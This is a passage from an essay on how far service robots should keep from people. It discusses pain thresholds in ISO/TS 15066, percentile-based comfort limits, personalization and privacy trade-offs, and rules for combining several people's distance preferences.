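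Complaints might not reveal the problem. Out of 1,000 patients, 119 from group A and 81 from group B feel crowded at the 102-centimeter limit. If everyone who felt crowded complained, most complaints would come from group A.

The clinic could instead require 80 percent coverage in each group. The limit is then the largest of the groups' 80 percent limits, here 137 centimeters. Patients wouldn't have to tell the robot which group they belong to, since everyone would get the same distance. But at that distance the robot can't hand anyone a cup.

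The clinic would also need much better data. A random sample of 41 patients would include about four people from group B, too few to estimate that group's limit. Researchers would have to recruit extra people from small groups, which they can do only for groups they have thought of.

Gao and colleagues' result suggests a possible solution. Suppose that replacing the robot's outstretched arm with a tray lowered every patient's comfort distance by 30 centimeters. A limit of 107 centimeters would then cover 80 percent of group B, and the robot could still come close enough for patients to take their cups. The clinic could test whether a tray has that effect in an afternoon, and it should do so before deciding that group B must put up with the robot.

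### Pain limits for industrial robots

Factories already use limits of this kind, though for pain rather than discomfort. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One method it allows, power and force limiting, lets a robot touch a worker as long as the force and pressure stay below limits set separately for 29 points on the body.

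Many of the pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study, summarized in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance organization. The researchers pressed a small plunger against the bodies of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, who signaled when the pressure began to hurt. At the tip of the index finger, the median pain threshold was 58 newtons, about the weight of a six-kilogram object. A tenth of the participants felt pain at 35 newtons or less, and another tenth felt none until the force reached at least 102 newtons.

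Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men had higher pain thresholds than women, and metal workers had higher ones than others, while age mattered little. The sample of 100 people included 57 men and 40 metal workers. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) calls the sample representative, but according to the project summary, the results don't readily apply to sick people. A person's pain threshold also changes from one time to another, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*.

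Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration* that the specification sets its limits at the third quartile, or 75th percentile, of people's pain thresholds. A limit at this level permits a force that hurts three people in four, because their thresholds are lower, so it protects only 25 percent of people from pain. By contrast, a comfort distance set at the 75th percentile keeps the robot far enough away for three people in four. A pain limit would have to be at the 25th percentile to protect as many.

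Behrens, an engineer at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for factory automation, and Pliske, a physician, ran their own tests. When they clamped a blunt object against people's breastbones, half of the readings showed pain by 59 newtons and three quarters by 90 newtons, the limit they proposed.

One defense of this choice is that the limits are meant to prevent injuries, with pain as an early warning. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations* supports the 75th percentile partly because its 37 participants suffered very few injuries, all mild. A well-run factory robot also shouldn't hit people often. These reasons don't apply to comfort limits, because a robot may come right up to its comfort limit every time it passes someone. A limit that three in four people find uncomfortable would therefore cause discomfort all day.

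The limits may be even less protective than the percentile suggests. For a fairly sharp object clamped against the abdomen, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons per square centimeter. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz test with a control group of about ten people and found a third quartile of only 40. Even their highest reading, 131, was below the permitted pressure. The two laboratories' force measurements were much more alike, which suggests that the disagreement comes largely from how each calculated pressure. Behrens and Pliske don't believe the Mainz pressure limits reflect people's real pain thresholds and urged standards bodies to replace them.

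A South Korean experiment supports them. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29. Their third-quartile threshold at the abdomen was 39 newtons per square centimeter, almost the same as in the German control group. The third quartile was below the ISO pressure limit at all 29 points and below the force limit at 28 of them. Since men had higher thresholds than women in Mainz, including women would probably have widened the gap.

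Yet Han and colleagues want looser limits because they think the current ones restrict robots so much that productivity suffers. They argue that the most pain their participants could bear rarely left more than a minor mark, and they propose setting limits by that maximum instead of by the onset of pain. Their measurements are useful to both sides, but the dispute is about how much pain a worker should risk so that a robot can move faster. The workers who would feel the pain have a better claim to decide that than the companies that would gain from the speed.

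The mix of people in the sample also matters. The later Korean experiment, with 37 participants, included only men because too few women applied. Fraunhofer researchers have built a statistical model that can calculate a limit for a workforce with any proportion of men, and they assumed 70 percent men when they proposed new limits. Their proposed limit for a blunt object clamped against the breastbone is 80 newtons, a force that the model predicts would already hurt about six in ten men and more than nine in ten women. The proportion of men expected in a factory would therefore affect how much pain a robot may cause a woman who works there.

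In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, reports that the second part of the revised standard incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, including power and force limiting. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, which is not a strong source for this, the numerical limits haven't changed, but companies that use the method now have to test their robots against them. If it is right, the revised standard still uses the third quartile and the pressure limits that Behrens and Pliske rejected.

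These standards probably don't apply to the clinic's robot. ISO (2025) appears to exclude places open to the public or non-working adults from the scope of the second part, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* appears to list healthcare among the uses that the first part excludes. This is fortunate, because thresholds from healthy workers would be a poor guide to what hurts a frail patient. But the history of the pain limits gives anyone who publishes a comfort limit good reason to say which people it protects, as well as which percentile it uses.

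### The case for a single limit

A single distance limit requires no personal data. The robot doesn't have to recognize faces, guess ages or remember that a patient was afraid last time. It only has to measure how far away people are. An inspector can also easily check the limit with a tape measure.

A single limit also protects people who can't complain. A man with dementia may not know how to stop the robot, and a woman who speaks a different language from the staff may not know that she is allowed to. Both get the same space as the most confident patient in the room. A system that responds to requests would help them only if someone else asked on their behalf.

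However, the protection depends on who was tested. If nobody with dementia took part in the stop-distance test, the clinic doesn't know whether its limit suits people with dementia. Most errors in measuring discomfort make people's comfort distances look shorter than they are, which is a reason to add some distance to the limit the percentile method produces.

A single limit also helps people learn what to expect. A patient who has seen the robot stop at the same distance from six other people knows where it will stop when it comes to her. If it stays farther away than she would like, she can see that it isn't avoiding her in particular.

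### Robots that freeze and patients who wait

The more room a robot has to leave around each person, the less room it has to move. Suppose two patients are standing against opposite walls of a corridor 3.2 meters wide, with their bodies centered 30 centimeters from the wall. A robot that drives exactly between them passes 130 centimeters from each. It can go through under the 102-centimeter limit, but under the 137-centimeter limit it has to wait until one of them leaves.

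The floor area closed to a robot grows faster than the distance it must keep from people. A limit of 102 centimeters closes off a circle of 3.3 square meters around each person, and a limit of 137 centimeters closes off 5.9, so a limit about a third longer closes off 80 percent more floor. In a waiting room of 60 square meters, the circles around ten people sitting well apart would total 33 square meters with the shorter limit and 59 with the longer one. Some floor would stay free because the circles would overlap and run into the walls, but the robot might not be able to get from one free patch to the next.

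Better sensors don't solve the freezing robot problem. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause pointed out that a robot can freeze in a dense crowd even if it predicts everyone's path perfectly. People get through crowds by making room for one another, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed concludes that there is no way through. Trautman and Krause proposed that the robot plan on the assumption that people will cooperate.

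A robot that gets past people by moving toward them and relying on them to give way can avoid collisions well, but it does less well on comfort. Most pedestrians will take half a step to the side without minding. A man with a new hip can't, and a woman who has already pulled her feet under her chair has nowhere else to put them. Such a robot needs some way to detect when nobody is moving, and it should then stop.

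A clinic could also set a shorter distance limit for its corridors than for its waiting room. Each limit would still apply to everyone, because it would depend on the place and not the person. People seem to expect less space in narrow places. But in Gao and colleagues' experiment, 36 of the 41 participants said the robot's closeness made them feel more constrained in the narrower room, although they didn't stop it any earlier. A shorter corridor limit would make people who already feel hemmed in more uncomfortable, so the clinic should use it only where the robot has no other route, and should slow the robot down there.

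A cautious limit can also keep people from getting what the robot is there to provide. With a limit of 137 centimeters, the invented clinic's robot can't hand over any cups. If a nurse needs a minute to deliver each one, 1,000 patients will take up almost 17 hours of nurses' time. Patients who can walk might take the cup from the robot themselves, since the limit restricts only the robot's movements, but those who can't will have to wait for the nurse. If group B consists largely of wheelchair users, the limit the clinic chose for their sake gives them the slowest service.

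A robot that keeps its distance can also seem cold. If patients felt about robots as Welsch and colleagues' students felt about a stranger, a patient who is comfortable at 80 centimeters would rate a robot at 137 centimeters about 26 points too far on their 100-point scale, and a typical patient in group B would rate one at 102 centimeters about 24 points too near. The larger limit would therefore annoy nine-tenths of the patients about as much as the smaller one would annoy the rest.

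That comparison probably makes excess distance look worse than it is. The students were rating a person they were facing, and few patients are likely to feel hurt because a machine stands a bit far away. A patient with a visible skin disease who is used to people keeping back may be an exception. For most people, the more serious drawback of a large minimum distance is the service they lose.

### When more distance is not more cautious

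Extra distance makes the robot more of a burden on some of the people it approaches, although the argument so far assumes that it at least makes the robot less of one.

A patient who is hard of hearing may need the robot to come closer. In an open space, the sound from a small loudspeaker drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so the robot's voice is almost five decibels quieter at 137 centimeters than at 80. Echoes in a real room reduce the difference somewhat, but they also make speech harder to understand. She may miss the robot's question about her allergies, or lean forward and strain to hear it, which is hardly more comfortable than having the robot a little nearer. If the robot turns up its volume, other people in the waiting room may overhear what medicine she takes.

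Similar problems arise with sight and movement. A patient with poor eyesight may be unable to read the robot's screen from 137 centimeters, where the letters look only 58 percent as large as they do from 80. An elderly man may fall if he leans out of his chair to reach a distant cup. A blind patient may walk into a robot that is waiting quietly in the aisle.

In the corridor with two patients, a robot that moves 20 centimeters away from one also moves 20 centimeters closer to the other. A wide detour may take the robot behind someone's back, where participants in Neggers and colleagues' study were less comfortable even at the larger distances. Slowing down keeps the robot beside people for longer. At 0.2 meters per second instead of 0.4, it needs ten seconds instead of five to pass people sitting on a two-meter bench.

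A designer can allow for some of these problems by setting a maximum distance as well as a minimum. If *U* is the farthest point from which a person can hear the robot, read its screen or reach the cup, the robot should stop at a distance *d* that satisfies

*L* ≤ *d* ≤ *U*

For most patients, the two distances will leave plenty of room. But if the limit *L* is 102 centimeters and a patient can follow the robot's speech only from within 90, no distance satisfies both conditions. The clinic could then change the robot, as with the arms and the tray, by having it print the question on a card, send the question to the patient's phone or transmit its voice directly to her hearing aid.

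She might also prefer the robot closer. The robot can't tell from across the room that she is hard of hearing, and it shouldn't guess from her age. A clinic that uses one cautious limit should therefore give patients an easy way to call the robot nearer.

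## Adjusting the limit to each person

A patient who calls the robot nearer changes the limit only for herself. A clinic could also ask patients to choose a setting in advance, let the robot learn from their reactions, or have its software infer a limit from the group a patient seems to belong to. These methods require different information about people and fail in different ways.

### Choosing a setting

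The first route needs an answer from the patient and some way for the robot to recognize her next time. Answering can be tiring. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways of asking ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing.

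Participants took about four minutes to complete a questionnaire and about six to comment in their own words, but they found commenting less demanding, both mentally and physically. In the third method, they saw two versions of the robot's behavior at a time and chose the one they preferred. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, and participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at half an hour to prevent exhaustion.

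A language model turned participants' free-form comments into rules, such as keeping a medium distance in general but a longer one when approaching from the side. This is difficult because a comment like "that scared me" could be about the robot's speed, its distance or the lack of a warning. Most participants agreed with the settings the software produced for them, but they only reviewed the rules, which no physical robot had yet followed. All of them could also speak or type, so the method wasn't tested with people who can do neither.

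Even a clear answer may be wrong, because someone who has never been around a robot can't know whether a "medium" setting will suit her. A patient who visits a clinic only once also has little reason to fill in a form about her preferences.

Sometimes the person who chooses the setting isn't the person the robot approaches. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes navigation software with four dials, each running from −1 to +1, that control how much room the robot leaves, which side it passes on, how readily it gives way and how carefully it avoids passing through groups. The software plans with a diffusion model, which starts with random paths and refines them step by step into usable ones. It calculates how each dial would change the path and adds those changes together, so an operator can combine settings without retraining the model.

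The researchers tested the dials in 500 simulated scenes. The distance dial gave these results while the others stayed at zero:

| Distance dial | Average distance to the nearest person | Time spent less than 1.5 seconds from a collision | Trips that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.27 m | 2.37% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 2.29 m | 1.94% | 0% |
| 0 | 2.38 m | 0.38% | 4% |
| +0.5 | 2.75 m | 0.03% | 9% |
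| +1 | 3.28 m | 0.02% | 5% |

The distance dial works, but unevenly. Turning it from −1 to 0 adds 11 centimeters to the average distance, while turning it from 0 to +1 adds 90. One dial can also counteract another. The robot spent 7.5 percent of its time between people who were walking together when only the group dial was at +1, and 17 percent when the distance dial was also at −1.

The simulated pedestrians avoided one another but ignored the robot, and they couldn't feel discomfort. Schaible and colleagues also ran the software on a real wheeled robot, which drove in the different styles without hitting anyone. They didn't ask anyone about their comfort, so nobody knows whether people with different comfort distances would each find a dial setting that suits them.

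### Learning from reactions

A robot can learn each patient's limit from what the patient does, so patients don't have to fill out the form. To do this, it needs a record of each patient's reactions, the clearest of which is stopping the robot.

In the invented clinic with groups A and B, comfort distances average 84 centimeters across all patients, with a standard deviation of 23.3. Before a new patient arrives, the robot has nothing else to go on. She stops it at 130 centimeters. Stops aren't exact, so the robot also has to allow for error. A standard deviation of 15 centimeters is reasonable, since repeated answers in Welsch and colleagues' experiment typically shifted by 10 to 15. The standard way to combine the two pieces of information is

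new estimate = *m* + *k* · (*x* − *m*), where *k* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *m* is the old estimate, *s* is its standard deviation, *x* is the distance at which she stopped the robot, and *e* is the standard deviation of the error. The weight *k* is close to 1 when patients differ greatly and stops are precise, and close to 0 when patients are much alike and stops are erratic. In this case,

*k* = 23.3² / (23.3² + 15²) ≈ 0.71

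new estimate = 84 + 0.71 · (130 − 84) ≈ 117 cm

new standard deviation = *s* · √(1 − *k*) ≈ 13 cm

One stop moves the estimate by 33 centimeters and nearly halves the uncertainty. A second stop at 130 would move it only another 6.

The new estimate is 13 centimeters closer than the 130 centimeters at which she stopped the robot. This makes statistical sense because few patients want that much room, so she probably pressed the button a little early. But if the robot used the estimate on her next visit, she would see it pass the point where she had told it to stop, and she might reasonably conclude that the button does nothing. The clinic should therefore keep the robot at 130 centimeters until she invites it closer, and use the estimate only for planning.

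The first encounter is the riskiest because the robot's uncertainty is greatest then and a patient stops it only after it has come too close. If it approached every new patient to the average distance of 84 centimeters, it would crowd nearly half of all patients and 96 percent of those in group B. Each of them would have to be uncomfortable once for the robot to learn, and it would learn very little from those who said nothing.

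A robot can avoid most of this by starting at the conservative default and learning from people's invitations to come closer. A man who beckons it from 102 centimeters to 60 shows what he likes without anyone being frightened. The robot learns more slowly with patients who never beckon, but the only drawback for them is having to reach farther for the cup.

What the robot learns can also go out of date. In *A personalized robot companion?* (Syrdal, Koay and colleagues, 2007), 33 staff and students at the University of Hertfordshire pressed a button when an approaching robot had come close enough. Twelve of them continued to meet the robot for five weeks. Their distances were about the same in the second week as in the first, but by the fifth week they let it come significantly closer. *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007) focuses on this habituation.

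For those twelve, a limit learned in the first week would have become slightly too cautious. It would be worse if a patient had a bad fall between visits and the robot still came as close as she had liked before the fall. The formula can allow for such changes by increasing the uncertainty over time. If preferences drift by about 15 centimeters in a month, the standard deviation grows from 13 back to nearly 20 centimeters before her next visit, and the weight on her next stop rises from 0.41 to 0.63.

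Subtler reactions are much less reliable than a button press. In Kushina and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, the average comfort rating fell only from 8.3 at two meters to 7.6 at half a meter, so the software had little difference to detect. The best model's published scores imply that it labeled 10 of 27 uncomfortable conversations comfortable. A robot that moved closer whenever it got that label would approach more than a third of the people who wanted it to stay back.

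Training the software on how people react to one another may not help either. In an earlier experiment, the best model for judging comfort between two people had an F1 score of 0.87. It was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the experiment with the robot, a transformer scored 0.57. The two experiments used different definitions of "comfortable", so the drop may not be due entirely to the robot.

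### Inferring a limit from a group

In the third route, the robot labels the patient using her face, name, badge or medical record, then looks up in a table what people with that label usually want. This seems to solve the problem of the first encounter, because it requires nothing from her. However, the label may be wrong, and even a correct one may be a poor guide to what she wants.

Syrdal and colleagues looked for traits that a robot could use to adapt to its user. They found no effect of age, academic background or computer skills on preferred distance, and no overall effect of gender or personality. However, men, but not women, let the robot come closer from the front right than from straight ahead. Extraverts also let it come closer than introverts did when participants had a button that stopped it, but this difference mostly disappeared when the button only recorded their wishes.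 Letting a robot come closer to all extraverts would therefore have suited only those who could stop it. These patterns come from a small sample at one university, with a median age of 23, and some may be due to chance.

CARESSES, a project funded by the EU and Japan, aimed to build care robots that adapt to people's cultures. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues, 2018) describes an early design that used a person's nationality to calculate how far away the robot should be during conversation. The calculation started from each country's individualism score, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fuzzy logic allowed a country to count as partly high and partly low in individualism, and the rules placed the robot farther from people in more individualistic countries, within a range of 45 to 120 centimeters. A second version added the user's gender.

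The design was inspired by an experiment in which Germans placed a small robot about 85 centimeters away for a conversation and Arabs placed it about 65 centimeters away. Bruno and colleagues checked their results against published data of this kind, not with users. The 42-country survey points the opposite way, since Saudis wanted more room from a stranger than Germans did. The survey was about people, so it doesn't prove the rule wrong for robots, but it shows how much the rule depends on which study a designer reads.

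The project ended with a trial in care homes. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) worked with 33 residents, of whom 15 described themselves as English, 15 as Indian and 3 as Japanese. Twelve residents spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with a Pepper robot that had been given each resident's culture in advance. Another 11 had a Pepper that started with generic guesses, so it might bow to an English resident or ask about sumo wrestling. Ten had no robot. In the second week, both versions adapted to what each resident had told them.

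Emotional well-being improved among residents with the culturally informed robot compared with those with no robot. But the culturally informed robot wasn't significantly better than the generic one. After two weeks, residents rated its cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28, against 21.3 for the generic version. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

It also never tested whether a robot should adapt its distance to culture. Staff put Pepper within about 90 centimeters of each resident. The researchers then asked the resident how close it should be, and Pepper stayed at the distance the resident chose.

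*S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) presents a greeting robot for events such as conferences. The robot scans a visitor's badge, looks up the nationality the visitor gave at registration and chooses a greeting, such as a bow for Japan, a namaste for India or an offered handshake for Germany. If there is no match, it nods and keeps a conservative distance. It then classifies the visitor as relaxed, neutral or stressed from her face, and makes smaller gestures if she is stressed. Nationality doesn't change its distance limits. The robot interacts only with people between 0.5 and 2.5 meters away, and it steps back from anyone closer.

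Hussain and colleagues have built a prototype but haven't tested it with users, so there is no evidence yet that people like it. They acknowledge that visitors may find a bow or a namaste from a machine patronizing. They suggest asking people at registration how they would like the robot to greet them, which someone who moved from Osaka to Paris at age two might well prefer.

The designers deliberately kept the robot from guessing culture from appearance, and estimates from the 42-country survey support their decision. A robot that ignores country has a typical error of about 42 centimeters in predicting how much room someone wants. Suppose another robot guesses people's countries from their faces and clothes, and its wrong guesses are random. Its typical error is 40 centimeters when the guess is right and 44 when it is wrong. If half its guesses are right, it does no better overall than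 the robot that ignores country, and if fewer are right, it does worse.

A robot that misjudges someone's background can do more harm than standing a few centimeters too close or too far away. A woman born and raised in the clinic's town may watch the robot greet six patients in the usual way and then bow to her, which shows her that the software has classified her as a foreigner.

### When a weak guess beats none

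In *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), who both worked on CARESSES, defend using group knowledge. They doubt that a robot could ever learn everything about a person from data alone. They propose that it start with probabilities based on what is known about the person's groups and revise them as the person talks and acts, so that someone who differs from their groups can soon correct the robot.

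The learning formula shows how much the starting point matters. In this table, the robot meets a patient from group B, whose members stop it at 120 centimeters on average, with a standard deviation of 20. She stops it at 130 every time.

| Stops so far | Estimate starting from all patients | Estimate starting from group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 cm | 120 cm |
| One | 117 cm | 126 cm |
| Two | 122 cm | 128 cm |
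| Three | 124 cm | 128 cm |

Knowledge about a patient's group helps most before the robot's first stop, when the robot is most likely to do harm. This is the best argument for starting with a weak guess based on the group. The robot has to stop somewhere, and using the average for all patients is also a guess, one that favors the majority.

But the invented groups differ by 40 centimeters, while two typical countries in the survey differ by about 15. If people within each country vary as much as the survey suggests, a single stop would reduce the effect of that 15-centimeter difference in starting limits to less than 2 centimeters. To gain this brief advantage, the clinic would have to record everyone's nationality, and it would sometimes get it wrong.

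Group knowledge is more useful when the robot can observe the fact that matters. If it sees a wheelchair, for example, it can leave room for the chair to turn. It could also wait a little farther away at first, but a wheelchair user may feel shunned if the robot always keeps farther from her than from other people, and she will have to reach farther for her cup. The robot should move closer as soon as she beckons. A camera can't, however, identify the patients who are in group B because somebody assaulted them.

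### The burden of having a profile

In one of Recchiuto and Sgorbissa's imagined scenes, Michele, a 72-year-old man who uses a wheelchair, lives with a robot that always hands him things from the right because his left arm is paralyzed. He is delighted and wonders how an appliance can know him so well. Someone presumably told the robot about his arm, but it may not have been Michele, since his daughter rented the robot.

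People who need unusual treatment from a robot have to reveal the most about themselves to get it. Shankar and colleagues' software takes a user's diagnosis and mobility aids as inputs. The occupational therapists who checked its reasoning marked it down slightly for not adjusting the robot to a diagnosis before the user had asked for anything. But the finished rules concern only speed, distance and announcements, so a clinic could store "stay two meters back" and delete the reason, or never ask for one.

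The robot's distance can still reveal a person's preference. If it stops three meters from one woman and one meter from everybody else, the other people in the waiting room will notice. Offering everyone the same few settings would help, because she would then be one of several patients who had picked the longest distance.

A robot that applies personal limits also has to recognize each person before it reaches their limit. If a patient needs three meters of space, the robot must identify her from farther away than that. Face recognition at that range may require more detail than people want a camera to record. In user studies for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), people generally preferred low-resolution or abstracted images, and the resolution they accepted depended on how close the robot was. Hussain and colleagues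 argue that people don't consent to a face scan by entering a public space, and that they should be able to use a robot without one.

A clinic can avoid most of this with colored cards. Patients would pick up a card at the door and put it on the arm of their chair, green for "come close" or red for "stay back". The robot would read the color from across the room without identifying anyone or storing anything. Patients would need to pick up a card at every visit, but that takes only a moment. Staff would have to offer a card to patients who can't see the colors or can't place a card themselves.

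Bystanders have no profile. A courier, an agency cleaner or a man collecting his mother will meet the robot without having chosen a setting. Personalization can make things worse for them. If most registered patients choose a short distance, the clinic may conclude that its default is too cautious and reduce it, even though it hasn't asked the people who depend on that default. Patients who refuse to be recognized are in the same position.

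Systems that watch people's reactions also work less well for some people. A woman with facial paralysis can't produce the expression that the software associates with stress, and a wheelchair user may be unable to lean away. A man whose face looks tense at rest may seem stressed all day, a problem Hussain and colleagues acknowledge. Shankar and colleagues' software handled small speech-recognition errors caused by mildly slurred speech, but they didn't test it on people whose speech is severely affected. The CARESSES trial excluded residents with poor cognitive performance, who would probably have had the most trouble telling a robot to move.

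Silence from any of these people shouldn't count as consent, so the robot should stay at the default unless they invite it closer.

The last difficulty is that the robot's owner usually controls the settings. In the simulation, turning SoGuDiff's distance dial from +1 to −1 raised the share of trips the robot finished from 95 to 100 percent. It also made the robot spend over a hundred times as much of its time less than a second and a half from a collision. A manager who chooses −1 gets the extra trips, but the people around the robot bear the added risk. They can't see the dial, and the manager may rarely be in the corridor.

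### A floor under every setting

The usual safeguard is a fixed floor, a distance that no setting can reduce. If *F* is the floor and *S* is the setting, the robot's limit is

*L* = max(*F*, *S*)

If a patient sets the robot's distance to 150 centimeters, the robot stops at 150. If someone sets it to 10 and the minimum is 50, the robot stops at 50.

A minimum distance can protect people from being hit or from being crowded, and these require different distances. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping physical safety as a hard constraint, separate from any comfort limit. The safety distance should depend on the robot's shape, speed, brakes and sensors. For example, a robot that takes half a second to react and then slows by one meter per second every second needs 28 centimeters to stop from 0.4 meters per second, and 1 meter to stop from 1 meter per second. Sensor errors add a little to these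 distances. Nobody should be able to waive the safety distance, including a patient who wants the robot close, but the robot can still come near her if it moves very slowly.

A limit that only prevents collisions can still let a robot make people uncomfortable. SoGuDiff keeps collision avoidance in a separate layer that its style dials can't switch off. This layer aims for a gap of 15 centimeters between the robot and a person, but it may allow a smaller one, and Schaible and colleagues warn that it "offers no safety guarantees." At the distance dial's lowest setting, −1, the personal space that the robot tries to stay out of is so small that any collision-free path already avoids it, so people get almost no protection beyond not being hit.

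S.E.A.G.R.'s minimum distance of 0.5 meters is closer to a minimum for comfort. Hussain and colleagues describe their range as consistent with Hall's social zone, but that zone begins at 1.22 meters, and 0.5 meters is barely outside the intimate zone. They chose the figure by reasoning from the literature and say it needs testing. So far, engineers have set the minimum for comfort, largely by default.

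Manufacturers are the right people to calculate a safety floor because they know how quickly their robots stop. They are less suited to setting a comfort floor because they want to please owners, who gain when a robot takes a shorter route, and owners are less suited for the same reason. A better choice would be a body that gains nothing from letting robots pass closer to people and that includes people who are likely to need more distance, such as wheelchair users and people who can't easily tell a robot to stop.

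A comfort floor, unlike a safety floor, also needs an exception. The patient who is hard of hearing may want the robot at 40 centimeters, and a rule meant to protect her shouldn't keep it at 100. The clinic can solve this by letting each patient bring the robot closer to herself, down to the safety floor, but not closer to the person in the next chair. The owner can increase the distance but never reduce it below the comfort floor.

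## Sharing a space among people with different limits

A patient can call the robot closer to herself but not closer to the person in the next chair. This works as long as the robot can approach one of them without approaching the other. Suppose two patients, a man and a woman, sit 70 centimeters apart. He is comfortable with the robot at 60 centimeters, and she wants it at least 140 away. If the robot approaches him from directly in front, it has to stop 121 centimeters from him to stay 140 from her. If it comes along the row from his other side, it can get within 70 centimeters of him. The robot should look for an approach like this before anyone has to compromise.

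Sometimes a robot can't keep a different distance from each person. For example, three patients with comfort distances of 60, 90 and 140 centimeters might be sitting in a tight semicircle. If the robot waits in front of them while a nurse looks for a missing prescription, it will be about equally far from all three.

### The mean, the median and the largest distance

The clinic could use the mean of the three distances, the median (the middle one), the midpoint between the two extremes, or the largest.

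| Rule | Limit | Patient comfortable at 60 cm | Patient comfortable at 90 cm | Patient comfortable at 140 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 97 cm | 37 cm farther than needed | 7 cm farther than needed | 43 cm too near |
| Median | 90 cm | 30 cm farther than needed | Exact | 50 cm too near |
| Midpoint | 100 cm | 40 cm farther than needed | 10 cm farther than needed | 40 cm too near |
| Largest | 140 cm | 80 cm farther than needed | 50 cm farther than needed | Exact |

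The median distance favors the patient in the middle, and the largest distance favors the one who needs the most room. The mean and the midpoint both still put the robot at least 40 centimeters too close to the third patient, though they look like compromises.

Economists and computer scientists study choices like this as "facility location" problems, in which a group has to settle on one point although its members prefer different ones. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of choosing a classroom's temperature. Choosing the median of people's preferred temperatures minimizes the total gap between those preferences and the actual temperature, which is a utilitarian aim. Choosing the midpoint between the lowest and highest preferences minimizes the largest gap for any one person, which is an egalitarian aim.

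Both results assume that a centimeter too near is no worse than a centimeter too far. The students in Welsch and colleagues' experiment minded a centimeter too near about three times as much. If the three patients reacted as those students did, their total discomfort would be 78 points at the mean distance, 81 at the median, 77 at the midpoint and 60 at the largest distance. The largest distance does not always give the lowest total, because the total also depends on how many people prefer each distance. If nine patients were comfortable at 60 centimeters and one at 140, keeping the robot at 140 would cause about three times as much total discomfort as keeping it at 60.

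The rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. Under the mean, the patient who wants 140 centimeters can get it by claiming to need 270. Under the midpoint, she only has to claim 220. The median is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can do better by lying. Her answer is already above the median, so exaggerating doesn't move it. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) notes that taking an extreme answer is also strategy-proof. If the largest answer sets the limit, the man who wants 60 centimeters can't lower it by lying, and the patient would only push the robot farther away than she likes by exaggerating.

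Setting the robot's distance to the largest anyone wants can still be unfair. A patient who sincerely wants the robot five meters away would keep it from serving anyone near her.

### Why groups are harder than individuals

For five people sitting together, the chance that a limit with 80 percent coverage leaves at least one of them uncomfortable is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or about two groups in three. To bring that down to one group in ten, the limit would need a coverage of about 98 percent.

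The calculation assumes that the five people's comfort levels are independent. Family members and friends may have similar comfort levels, in which case fewer groups will include an uncomfortable person, but more will include several.

The largest distance has the opposite problem, because it tends to grow with the size of the group. The 42-country survey suggests that people in a typical country want an average of 103 centimeters from a stranger, with a spread of 40 centimeters. In such a country, the largest comfort distance would average about 150 centimeters among five people and about 178 among 20. The robot would have to keep farther away as the room filled up, even though it would have less space to do so.

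### Weighing reasons instead of distances

None of these rules accounts for why people want the distance they do. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* that most research on personalizing robots considers only one user. They propose software that weighs people's reasons, and demonstrate it with a robot that mediates between a caregiver and the person receiving care while assessing that person's frailty.

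Each option and each reason starts with a base score between 0 and 1. Reasons can support an option or count against it. If *b* is an option's base score and *E* is the total strength of the reasons for it minus the total strength of those against it, the option's final strength is

*b* + (1 − *b*) · *E*² / (1 + *E*²) when *E* is positive

*b* − *b* · *E*² / (1 + *E*²) when *E* is zero or negative

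Suppose the option is to stop the robot 90 centimeters from a patient, with a base score of 0.5. A nurse supports it because the patient has to read the screen (0.8), and the patient opposes it because the robot frightens him (0.6). *E* is 0.2, which raises the option's strength to 0.52. The patient then adds a second objection, that he can't step back (0.7). *E* falls to −0.5 and the strength to 0.40, so the robot would choose another option if one scored higher.

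With this method, anyone can look up which reason changed the result, and staff can add a new one without retraining the software. But somebody still has to make the moral judgment that reading a screen is worth 0.8 and being frightened 0.6. The method also favors people who are good at giving reasons, because every further objection weakens an option, and a man with dementia may offer none.

### Meta's Personal Boundary

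Since 2022, Meta has used a rule for combining people's limits in Horizon Worlds, a virtual reality platform where people meet as avatars. In February of that year, Sharma (2022) announced in *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues* that avatars would stay almost four feet (about 1.2 meters) apart. An avatar that reached another's boundary stopped moving forward. Meta hoped the boundary would establish norms of behavior in a new medium, so at first it was always on, and people had to stretch out their arms to high-five.

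In March 2022, after hearing from users, Meta let them choose among three settings: on for everyone, on only for people they don't know, or off. When two people with different settings meet, the more restrictive setting applies. If one has turned the boundary off and the other has it on for everyone, they stay a few feet apart. As with the three patients, the larger distance wins:

gap = max(*S*₁, *S*₂)

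where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the distances that the two people's settings require.

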